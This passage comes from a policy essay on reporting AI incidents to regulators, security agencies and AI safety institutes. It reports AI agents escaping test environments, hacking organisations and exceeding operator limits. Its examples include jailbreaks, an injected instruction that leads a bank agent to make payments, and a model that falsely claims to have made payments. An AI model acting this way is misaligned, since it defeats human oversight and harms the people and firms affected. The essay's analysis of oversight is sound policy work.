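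Mandatory reporting has advanced furthest. By November 2025, China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to the conference version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California doesn't keep developers' reports apart from enforcement, because the Attorney General can see them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended a similar combination, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also suggested excusing developers from some mandatory reporting if they tested their models thoroughly before release and published a summary. This seems a poor trade, since incident reports are most useful for finding the faults that testing missed.

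### What a safe harbour would cover

Kara recommends a safe harbour for companies that report early. A safe harbour for incident reports would protect the people and companies responsible for an AI system when they disclose its failures. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a different kind of safe harbour, to protect independent researchers, whom AI companies could ban or sue for testing their models.

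A version based on the aviation rules could cover:

- the report itself, which no regulator could use to punish the reporter;
- fines and suspensions for an unintentional violation, if the report arrived within about 10 days of its discovery;
- an employee's job, so that an employer could not dismiss somebody for reporting.

The penalty waiver would exclude deliberate violations, crimes, serious harm and repeated failures to fix the same fault. It should leave regulators free to order repairs. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke the rules when it waives the penalty, and an AI regulator could likewise make a hospital stop using a faulty tool without fining the hospital.

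A safe harbour gives a company a financial reason to report a violation only if the share of the fine that remains is smaller than the chance of being caught without reporting. Suppose the fine is $10 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering the violation on its own. Keeping quiet then costs the company an average of $2 million. If the safe harbour halves the fine, reporting costs $5 million, so the company still does better by keeping quiet. The reduced fine has to be below $2 million, a discount of more than 80%.

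A legal duty to report changes this calculation. If the law adds a $20 million penalty for concealment, a company that stays silent has a 20% chance of paying $30 million, or $6 million on average. Reporting is then cheaper even if it only halves the fine. Real companies would also count lawsuits and bad publicity, so they would need a larger discount or a greater chance of discovery. *The California Report* notes that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with reactions to vaccines, so a duty may work better alongside a safe harbour.

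### Victims, courts and the public

The most serious objection to confidential reporting is that it could help companies hide what they have done. Victims would be worse off, while the lessons from the reports would mainly help others. A patient harmed by an AI tool might never learn that the hospital had reported the same fault a month earlier. A court might not see the report, and the public would not know which companies had the worst records.

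Part of the answer is to keep reports of grave harm out of the confidential channel. NASA does not treat accident reports as confidential, and an AI institute could likewise send any report of a death or serious injury to the regulator with the names attached. An independent investigator could then publish its findings. Patients would still be unable to find out about earlier near misses at their own hospital.

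Published summaries would let the public learn from incidents without naming those involved. NASA does this well, with a database that people have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006 and a newsletter that typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year. An AI institute could publish the faults it had found in each model used by many deployers, and a patient's lawyer could check whether the patient's case matched. If only the developer knew about a fault, however, naming the model would also identify the developer, and the institute would have to choose between informing the public and keeping its source.

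The law could also protect the report but not the facts in it. If the patient sued, the court could demand the hospital's records and the tool's logs and question the nurse under oath, but it could not demand the nurse's report to the institute. A company could not make an existing document secret by attaching a copy to a report. This seems a fair compromise, and some protection from the courts is probably necessary. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports, although they might not act as they said.

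The compromise fails if the confidential report is the only record of the facts. Wei and Heim warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, and a company with a confidential channel could describe a failure there and then delete its logs. Any safe harbour should therefore require the reporter to preserve the evidence. Victims also need to know that there are records to ask for. A patient may not know that an AI tool wrote the summary, so the hospital should have to tell patients when such a tool has harmed them, whether or not anyone has filed a confidential report.

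## The case for reporting to security agencies first

NASA's analysts may take a few days to screen a pilot's report. That is fast enough for a report about a confusing runway marking, but an AI agent inside a power company's control systems could cut off a city's electricity in one night.

Supporters of this option want developers to tell a security agency first, at least about incidents such as an attack on the electricity grid. Suppose a developer discovers late on a Saturday that somebody is using its model for such an attack. Its logs show the attacker's internet addresses, a flaw in software that dozens of power stations run, and working instructions for exploiting it. The energy regulator may have nobody on duty until Monday. If the developer emailed the logs anyway, anyone who broke into the regulator's inbox could repeat the attack. A security agency has secure networks and staff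 cleared to read secret material, and its intelligence may reveal whether the attacker works for a foreign government.

The danger need not involve a human attacker. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when people lose control of an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They warn that critical failures of advanced models could disrupt many essential services at once, and argue for preparing emergency plans in advance. Such a plan needs a single contact point, which the regulator of one industry could not easily run.

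### The October 2026 guidance

The United States began building such a route in October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the American counterpart of an AI safety institute. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

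A control incident is a significant action that an AI agent takes without anyone's instruction and that compromises limits set by its operator. These limits may be stated or implied, and their purpose may be to keep the agent on its task or under human oversight.

The guidance also covers near misses, events that carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. For example, an engineer might notice that a test agent could reach a live payment system, and cut the connection before the agent used it.

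These definitions cover more than the reporting laws in the EU and California, because a control incident can happen during development or testing and need not affect any outsider. Hoefer thinks Anthropic's visa applications look a lot like a control incident, although none of those laws seems to have required a report.

The NSA's own announcement (2026) defines control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as "significant actions with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer who had read only the announcement might not report an agent that left its test environment and then did nothing, though the guidance could count that as an incident. The guidance lists severity scores as an area for future work, so developers have to judge for themselves what is "significant".

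An event is a cybersecurity incident if its target is a computer system or the system's information, and a control incident if an AI causes it, so one event can be both.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's network without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| A bank's agent makes payments that nobody instructed | Yes | Not necessarily |
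| A criminal hides an instruction in a document, and the bank's agent makes the payments | Not primarily | Probably |
| A hospital tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary | Probably not | No |

The guidance ends with three reporting practices: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. The first would have helped the Philadelphia police most, who waited two months to hear about the false tip, because it calls for the developer to contact them directly.

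Hoefer describes channels to three government agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, so the American institute can hear about an incident at the same time as the security agencies. But none of the three supervises banks or approves medicines. A sector regulator would have to learn about the incident from one of them, from the affected firm or from whatever the developer published.

### The White House task force

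President Trump named the four leaders of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

Within days the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. The visa applications prompted the order, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

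On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and assigned Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, to build a reporting system. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This scope is broader than that of the guidance. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, is not primarily a control incident because the user instructed the behaviour.

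The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. By early December 2026, less than halfway through, the task force does not appear to have published a reporting form, a deadline or a list of who will see the reports. A developer that discovered a break-in then would have known it had to report immediately, but not exactly what to send or who would read it.

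### Ortega's incident regime

Alejandro Ortega, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposed a mandatory system a year and a half earlier in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The paper deals only with extreme threats, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. The proposed system has three phases.

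**Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose such a threat. Each claim needs evidence. The developer might claim that the model can't help a novice find security flaws, and support this with an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it. After release, the developer must report any event that weakens a claim in the case.

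A developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, for example through an emergency phone line that is always open. The first report describes what happened, its effects and what the developer has done about it. If necessary, the agency coordinates companies and other public bodies to contain the harm.

Reporting to a security agency first can strengthen defences. The agency can demand documents and access to the model to find the root cause. It can then order every relevant developer, not only the one that reported, to improve its safeguards.

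Ortega illustrates the phases with an attack on the electricity grid. A developer finds that somebody has used its model to write convincing fake emails to the grid's employees. The developer had claimed in its national security case that nobody could get past the model's safeguards, so the event is reportable, and it phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet taken place, and gives the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later it begins a fuller investigation and finds a new way around the software that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The agency then makes all developers test their models against similar tricks before release.

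The rule about weakened claims is meant to be easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" harm. An engineer at an AI company may not know whether an attack could plausibly shut down a water treatment plant, but should find it easier to check the event against a document that the company's experts wrote earlier.

How much easier this is depends on how precise the claims are. Suppose the claim is that the safeguards block at least 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. One success in 1,000 such requests is consistent with that claim, which allows for ten, but thirty would count heavily against it. If the claim is only that the safeguards are "robust", a single success might weaken it, and two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it does. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for further research.

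Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each claim could create something to report. Ortega suggests the agency could review the cases and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would catch more incidents but bring back some of the vagueness the rule is supposed to remove.

The proposal covers only models that the public can already use. It would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. Ortega notes, however, that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

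### Lessons from reactors, laboratories and aircraft

Ortega justifies each phase by comparison with three American industries in which the worst accidents could kill thousands of people.

| Industry | What operators must report | How fast | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Faults in safety systems, even if nobody needed the system at the time | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigates and can change the safety rules |
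| Life sciences | An organism that escapes containment, even if nobody comes close to falling ill | Within 24 hours | For the most dangerous organisms, federal inspectors can enter laboratories without warning |
| Aviation | Accidents and some malfunctions that cause no harm | Immediately | The National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and the FAA makes the rules |

In 2024, for example, the operator of a nuclear plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, even though nothing suggested the reactor would melt down. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant.

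These are good precedents for short deadlines, near-miss reporting and giving the recipient real powers, but much weaker evidence for sending reports to a security agency, because none of the recipients is one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA are both sector regulators, and the FAA closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. Ortega refers only to "a government agency", without specifying which. A well-equipped regulator with staff on duty overnight could do the same job if it could also protect the secrets in the reports.

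### What a bank or medicines regulator would hear

Suppose a bank's AI agent makes payments that nobody told it to make. Under the October guidance, the bank or the model's developer could notify NIST, the NSA and CISA. The bank's supervisor would find out only if its own rules required a report or somebody passed on the notification.

The task force might provide another route. Its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so news of a threat to banks could reach the Treasury. But he does not supervise individual banks from day to day and would have to tell the officials who do. In Ortega's system, the payments would be reportable only if they weakened a claim about national security, though Ortega says a case might cover the danger that automated trading poses to the financial system.

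A medicines regulator would probably hear less. Suppose a drug company uses an AI tool to sort patients' reports of side effects, and the tool files a dangerous reaction as harmless. Nobody has attacked the tool, and it has stuck to its task but done it badly. This is probably not a control incident and would hardly weaken a national security case, so neither system would produce a report.

If an agent had deleted the patients' reports without being told to, that could be a control incident, but the details would go to three agencies that are not responsible for medicines. In Ortega's plan, a medicines regulator might have a large role only after a biological attack, when the agency could coordinate other public bodies to speed up vaccine production.

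### Secrecy and delay

A security agency may classify a whole file because of one sensitive detail, such as how it traced the attacker. A bank supervisor without clearance would then learn nothing, and one with clearance might know that a model was dangerous but be unable to tell the banks why they should stop using it.

The delay before the health regulator can warn hospitals could let an attack spread. If an AI agent broke into another hospital every half hour, it would reach four more during a two-hour delay and 48 more during a full day's delay.

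Handling reports in secret does not have to take that long. American defence contractors must report certain cyber incidents to DC3, the Pentagon's cyber crime centre. DC3 makes copies available to government users on a secret network within two hours of receiving a report. Only certain bodies may see details that identify the contractor, including those whose work the information affects and those that help to detect, diagnose or mitigate incidents. A similar rule for AI could add the bank supervisor to those bodies whenever an incident affected banks.

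This would work only if the supervisor had staff with clearance and a terminal on the secret network. Clearing two or three people at each regulator seems worthwhile to get an early warning. The agency would also have to write an unclassified extract that the supervisor could pass on to firms.

Even so, officials have to remember to involve the regulators. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) noted in early October that CISA had no visible part in the task force, although it is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. CISA was still missing a month later, when experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that its absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. CISA helped write the October guidance, so it may receive some reports through that channel. But a developer that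 reported only to the task force might leave out the agency best placed to warn a water company.

Security agencies can choose to be open. India's CERT-In published its warning about AI agents in Indian organisations' live systems, so any regulator could read it. But CERT-In's job is to defend computers, while the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence. An agency with both jobs might want to use a newly discovered flaw against another country before anyone repairs it. Sending reports first to a purely defensive agency would reduce this conflict of interest.

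### Threats in place of a legal duty

The American arrangements depend on cooperation. The guidance is voluntary, and according to the White House account that Stan cites, the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. In September, AI chief executives did sign an accord with Trump that he calls "morally binding".

The government can also use executive tools, including export controls, to pressure companies. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael promised to use them against companies that refused to work with the government. Losing foreign customers would hurt a large developer far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

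But export controls are a clumsy way to enforce reporting. A government is unlikely to cut off a leading company's exports because one report arrived two weeks late, and the company knows this. The threat is more believable when a company refuses to cooperate, but refusal is rarer than delay. Ortega's fixed 24-hour limit, backed by a legal duty, would deal better with late reports.

Companies may also hesitate to report incidents because the reports could be used against them. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when the engineers knew, would be as useful to a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Classifying a report might keep it from outsiders, but would not by itself stop the government from using it against the company. A security agency would therefore need rules like those that separate reports made to NASA from the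 FAA's penalties.

### Harms that are not security matters

Most of the harms that sector regulators deal with, such as a lending model that rejects creditworthy applicants or a phone network that serves one side of a district badly, do not threaten national security. Security agency staff whose job is to look for foreign hackers would probably give reports of these harms low priority.

Ortega avoids this problem by leaving other harms to other systems. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to specific public purposes. By that principle, a security agency is a sensible first recipient for reports meant to stop an attack in progress, but it only delays reports meant to show which models discriminate.

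Incidents are harder to sort when nobody yet knows the cause. A bank that finds strange payments at midnight can't tell whether a foreign government, a thief or its own AI agent made them. If it waits to find out, it may lose the hours that justify going to a security agency at all. The bank should therefore send a short notice to both the agency and its supervisor that night, and give the sensitive logs only to the agency until somebody establishes the cause.

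## What the institute and a regulator may tell each other

The first body to hear about the bank's midnight payments has to decide how much to tell the others. That decision is especially hard for an AI safety institute, because much of what it knows about new models comes from developers that share it voluntarily.

Suppose a developer lets the institute test a new model and includes a confidential note in which its engineers report that the model occasionally tells users it has made a payment when it has not. Several banks plan to start using the model next week. If the institute shows the note to the banking supervisor, the developer may leave such notes out in future. Otherwise, the supervisor may let the banks go ahead, and some customers will miss rent payments they think they have made.

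Supporters of confidential reporting would keep the note confidential, since breaking one promise could deter many later warnings. Supporters of sector regulators would answer that only the supervisor can stop the banks. The institute would not have to choose if the developer had a legal duty to tell the supervisor directly, but existing duties mostly don't cover faults that have not yet hurt anybody.

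### What the British institute's access rests on

The AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only because developers let it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute also keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress on AI agents, so the country would lose some of that contact as well as test results if developers withdrew.

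Most of what the institute promises in return is unknown, because its detailed testing agreements do not appear to be public. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute may warn a regulator without asking the developer, or whether the developer gets time to fix the fault first. A regulator that doesn't know what the institute is allowed to share may take its silence as a sign that all is well.

A developer can punish an evaluator without ending their partnership by showing it less. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let a team from the testing organisation Apollo Research work inside the company. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outside researchers warned that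 the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*).

The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had negotiated the right to talk about its limits. A government institute that depended on the same company might prefer to keep quiet. Such an institute can also lose access through no fault of its own, as when the Trump administration temporarily barred foreign testers from the newest American models.

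### What developers accepted in 2026

More is publicly known about the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators in 2026 than about the British institute's terms. The evaluators' terms show which secrets developers will share and on what conditions.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers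 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data and staff, for four months |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

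Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that there was no veto. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication.

Redaction can be fairly narrow in practice. Anthropic showed METR the full text of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. Readers of the public version could learn that an outside organization had seen the redacted text, though they could not see it themselves.

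OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research gives extra protection to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what an engineer told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain such conditions as an essential part of the agreement.

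Outsiders see less in shorter projects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The review could show whether the tests catch deception, but not necessarily whether a bank should use the model.

Together, these terms suggest that developers mind publication more than they mind a trusted outsider knowing their secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. The institute would need to share very little of this information to warn the banking supervisor which version invents payments, and how often.

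Neither METR nor Apollo can fine anybody. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom supervisors place inside banks, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can restrict what the bank does. A developer willing to show METR a fault might be less willing if METR would then tell a regulator.

### What the law allows

Even if the developer, the institute and the regulator all want to share a report, the body holding it may need a legal gateway, a provision of law that permits it to disclose confidential information to another public body.

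Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is a crime for British financial regulators to disclose a firm's confidential information without consent, unless a legal exception called a gateway applies. One gateway covers recipients and purposes listed in Treasury regulations. A supervisor with a report about a bank's AI agent would have to check whether that list covers the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry. If not, the supervisor could ask the bank for consent, or send a summary from which nobody could identify a firm, since the Act does not treat such a summary as confidential.

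Article 78 of the EU's AI Act takes a more general approach. Suppose a national authority is investigating a hospital triage tool that underrates chest pain in younger patients and wants help from the country's AI institute.

1. **Everyone applying the Act has to protect what they learn.** This covers trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections, legal proceedings, national security and classified information. If the institute helps to apply the Act, the same duty binds its staff.
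2. **The authority may ask only for data that is strictly necessary** to assess the risk and use its powers. It could probably justify asking for the tool's logs on patients with chest pain, but not for every conversation the underlying model has ever had.
3. **It has to secure the data and delete it** once it no longer needs the data for the original purpose.
4. **Existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings still apply.** The authority can therefore use them to warn hospitals, without attaching the source code.

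The fourth rule stops the confidentiality duty from blocking disclosures that other laws permit, but it does not itself permit any. A national institute with no formal role under the Act might therefore still have no right to the file unless its government gave it one.

Article 78 also has a special rule for AI used by the police and by border, immigration and asylum authorities. If disclosing information received in confidence would endanger public or national security, the authority that received it must consult the deployer and the authority that sent it before disclosing it, but does not need their consent.

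**Trade secrets** are a smaller obstacle than developers sometimes suggest. EU law protects information if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training method can easily meet these conditions, but the fact that a product on sale invents payments can hardly do so, because any customer might notice it. The institute can usually describe the fault without describing how the developer built the model.

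Personal data causes more trouble in the other direction, when a regulator wants to send logs to the institute. The triage tool's logs contain patients' symptoms and medical histories, and European and British data protection law treats health data especially strictly. The regulator could replace the real patients with invented ones, but the fault may depend on an odd detail in the original notes and disappear when that detail is removed. Somebody therefore has to run the invented case through the tool first to check that the fault still occurs.

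The same laws restrict the use of personal data for a new purpose. If a bank gave the institute customers' chat logs to help find a fault, the supervisor could not assume it could use them in a case against the bank. The agreement should state the permitted uses before anybody sends a file. The deletion rule is also hard to reconcile with the institute's need to keep logs for later tests.

**Freedom-of-information requests** could make a confidential warning public. In Britain anyone can ask a public body for the information it holds. The law has exemptions for information received in confidence and for commercial interests, but officials must weigh the public interest before applying the commercial one, and a developer can't know in advance how they will decide. Information from the security agencies is exempt automatically, but the AI Security Institute is part of an ordinary ministry and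 is not on the list of bodies that qualify.

**Classification** can block a report even where a gateway exists, if nobody at the supervisor has clearance.

### A British precedent from cyber security

The closest working model for an institute and a regulator is an agreement between two British bodies that both deal with cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations that hackers have attacked. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and can fine those organisations for poor security. They signed their *Memorandum of Understanding* on 12 September 2023.

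If hackers steal a retailer's customer records and the retailer calls the NCSC, the NCSC will not tell the Commissioner what the retailer said unless the retailer consents. Doing so without consent might break the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows GCHQ to disclose information only where its statutory functions or criminal proceedings require it.

If the NCSC thinks the retailer may have a legal duty to report the attack, it reminds the retailer to consider its obligations. But it won't give an opinion on whether the duty applies, and it won't file the report for the retailer.

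The Commissioner can share information with the NCSC more freely. It can send details of incidents, usually anonymised and combined, but sometimes about a named organisation. Under the rules for network and information systems, which cover some digital services, the Commissioner must forward incident reports to the NCSC. For other attacks of national significance, the Commissioner only encourages the victim to call the NCSC. The NCSC sends the Commissioner assessments of threats to regulated organisations, and these need not reveal which victims supplied the evidence.

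The retailer gains in two ways from cooperating. Just after the attack, the Commissioner will try to let it concentrate on working with the NCSC and repairing the damage. The Commissioner also promised to look favourably on victims of nationally significant attacks who report to the NCSC, and to consider being more specific about how reporting would affect fines. The legal blog Inside Privacy expected companies to be particularly interested in a reduction in fines, but this remained only a possibility, so a company's lawyer could not estimate its size.

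The NCSC and the Commissioner also agreed how to handle secrets. Anything the NCSC supplies is exempt from freedom-of-information requests to the Commissioner. For highly classified or particularly sensitive material, the Commissioner may have to limit access to named people or those with clearance.

The agreement is not legally binding, and the two bodies planned to review it every two years. In September 2024 the Commissioner signed a similar agreement with the National Crime Agency, with almost the same consent rule, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. This second agreement suggests that the Commissioner found the model acceptable, though it doesn't show that more victims came forward.

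An AI institute could copy most of this, including having the NCSC give technical advice while the Commissioner remains responsible for decisions. But the consent rule works in cyber security partly because the Commissioner has another source of information. British law requires organisations to report most serious breaches of personal data to the Commissioner within 72 hours, whatever they have told the NCSC, so the retailer has to report the theft even if it refuses consent.

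The banking supervisor has no such backup for the developer's note, because Britain has no general law requiring AI developers to report faults. If Britain copied the consent rule without the reporting duty behind it, the developer would decide whether the supervisor heard about a fault.

### How common such arrangements are

Almost nobody has counted how many countries have formal arrangements for sharing AI incident information between institutions. The closest is the World Internet Conference study of November 2026, which grades 24 countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India and Australia, on 22 measures. About a quarter of them, roughly six, did well on the measure covering incident reporting and near misses.

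That figure is weak evidence about sharing between institutions. Only one of the measure's six tests checks for formal arrangements to share incident information between institutions or to notify the public. To be in the successful quarter, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of having handled a specific incident. It could meet all three requirements without its agencies sharing information with each other.

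Only the highest grade requires a country to pass the sharing test, and notifying the public is enough to pass. The study does not publish separate results for this test, so it can't show which countries have formal arrangements between institutions.

The scoring rules may also miss arrangements that could be useful. The researchers counted only rules and channels that specifically address AI, which would exclude the agreement between the NCSC and the Commissioner. They relied on public information, so a confidential agreement between an institute and a supervisor would not appear.

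The study rated coordination between agencies on AI as stable in more than half of the countries. A country can get this rating with a coordinating body, a regulator with legal powers and some published guidance, none of which requires anyone to pass on an incident file.

### Four rules for sharing

A country that wanted a formal arrangement could choose among four rules. Each would change what developers tell the institute in the first place.

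| Rule | Developer | Institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never without consent | Can speak freely, and can refuse consent when the news is worst | Keeps its access, but may have to watch a fault spread | Can't rely on the institute's silence |
| Warning without source | Loses less by being candid | Has to make sure the warning doesn't reveal who supplied it | Can look for the fault early, but needs its own evidence for an order |
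| Mandatory above a danger threshold | Knows which findings will travel, and may avoid looking for them | Can't give in to pressure to stay silent | Hears about the worst faults but not the rest |
| Full access | Shows as little as it can | Becomes the regulator's laboratory | Sees everything the institute has, and may take the blame for missing something |

Whether full access is the best rule for regulators depends on how developers react to it. Suppose there are ten serious faults in a year. Under the consent rule, developers report eight to the institute and agree to share four of those with regulators. Under full access, developers report only five, and regulators hear about all of them. Regulators then hear about one more fault than under the consent rule, but the institute misses three that it could have helped to fix. If developers reported only three, regulators would also hear about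 fewer faults than under the consent rule.

The numbers are invented, and the comparison also depends on which faults developers hide. A company is most likely to refuse consent when a fault could delay a profitable release, so the four faults that reach regulators under the consent rule may be the least important. Full access makes more sense if a law compels developers to open their models to testers, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes for Britain. Without such a law, full access mostly gives developers a reason not to submit their models for testing.

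Leaving the source out of a warning conceals it best after a model's release, when thousands of customers can observe the same behaviour. Before release, the developer will know at once where the warning came from.

The rule can also make a regulator's orders harder to defend. If a supervisor orders banks to stop using a model and the developer challenges the order in court, the supervisor will have to produce evidence, and the institute's warning alone may not be enough. The supervisor could use the warning to decide what information to request from the banks, and base the order on their answers.

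An advantage of a mandatory rule is that the developer knows the terms before it signs. For example, if a firm is using a model or is about to, and the institute's testers reproduce a fault in it that could kill somebody or disrupt an essential service, the institute might have to tell the relevant regulator within two days. The developer could comment on the wording of the warning but could not block it. The developer might still steer the institute away from tests likely to find such a fault, so the institute needs to choose at least some of its own tests.

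The threshold also has to be precise so that sharing information doesn't trigger reporting duties by accident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, covers the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities but takes no part in mandatory reporting. The slides caution against sharing schemes that create this risk. If a casual remark to the institute could trigger a formal report, engineers would bring lawyers to their calls. A clear threshold lets them discuss lesser problems without that worry, and a safe harbour could make them more willing to discuss serious ones.

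An institute that depends on developers' goodwill should probably be required to tell regulators about grave dangers, allowed to warn them about lesser faults without revealing the source, and allowed to hand over a developer's own documents only with consent. The regulator should know these terms so that it understands what it means when the institute reports nothing.

The note about invented payments would probably fall below a threshold set at deaths and disrupted services. The institute could instead wait until the banks' version is available, run its own payment tests and send the supervisor the results. The supervisor would then learn about the fault without seeing the note, though perhaps a few days after the first customers. Apollo has similar freedom at OpenAI, where it can publish what an engineer said if it can independently establish the same thing.

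The developer may still object that the institute knew where to look only because of the note. Whether that breaks the institute's promise depends on its terms, so the testing agreement should state whether staff may use confidential information to choose their tests, as well as whether they may repeat it.

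## One incident, several authorities: routing a report

When a bank's AI agent makes payments that nobody authorised, the bank may have to tell its supervisor, the data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency and, if it has shareholders, a financial markets regulator. Each may have its own form and deadline. Supporters of sector regulators would keep these duties separate and let the authorities share the reports they receive, while supporters of a central body would have the bank send a single report to one place.

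Too few AI incidents have gone through either arrangement to compare the two. Cyberattacks offer better evidence because American companies already report them to many agencies, and the government has spent years trying to combine the reporting duties.

### One cyberattack, several reports

In *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies. Of these, 48 require companies to report incidents, to a total of 27 agencies. Fifteen of the 48 are for financial services and four for healthcare.

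Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) summarises an earlier government count, which found 45 reporting duties at 22 agencies. The two counts used different methods, so the small rise doesn't mean much. Healey adds that companies faced 13 forms and 10 websites, and that only three of the 22 agencies accepted another agency's form.

On 16 July GAO asked six industry representatives, two each from energy, finance and healthcare, how reporting one incident to several agencies works in practice. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of the panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says finance participants described three deadlines for a single incident: 72 hours for the credit union regulator, 24 to 72 hours under a proposed rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA, and four business days for the stock market regulator, the Securities and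 Exchange Commission (SEC). Each agency also defines a reportable incident differently.

The deadlines may not start at the same time. *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations* (Healey and Dab, 2024) explains that the SEC's four days begin only once a company has decided that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. If a company discovered a break-in on a Friday morning and decided the following Wednesday that it was material, it would have to report to CISA by Monday morning but could wait until Tuesday of the next week to tell the SEC.

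GAO had heard similar complaints at a panel in September 2025. According to the March edition of GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), one participant's industry already had to notify its regulator within an hour and would also have to report to CISA. Another participant wanted to "spend time responding to an incident instead of checking boxes".

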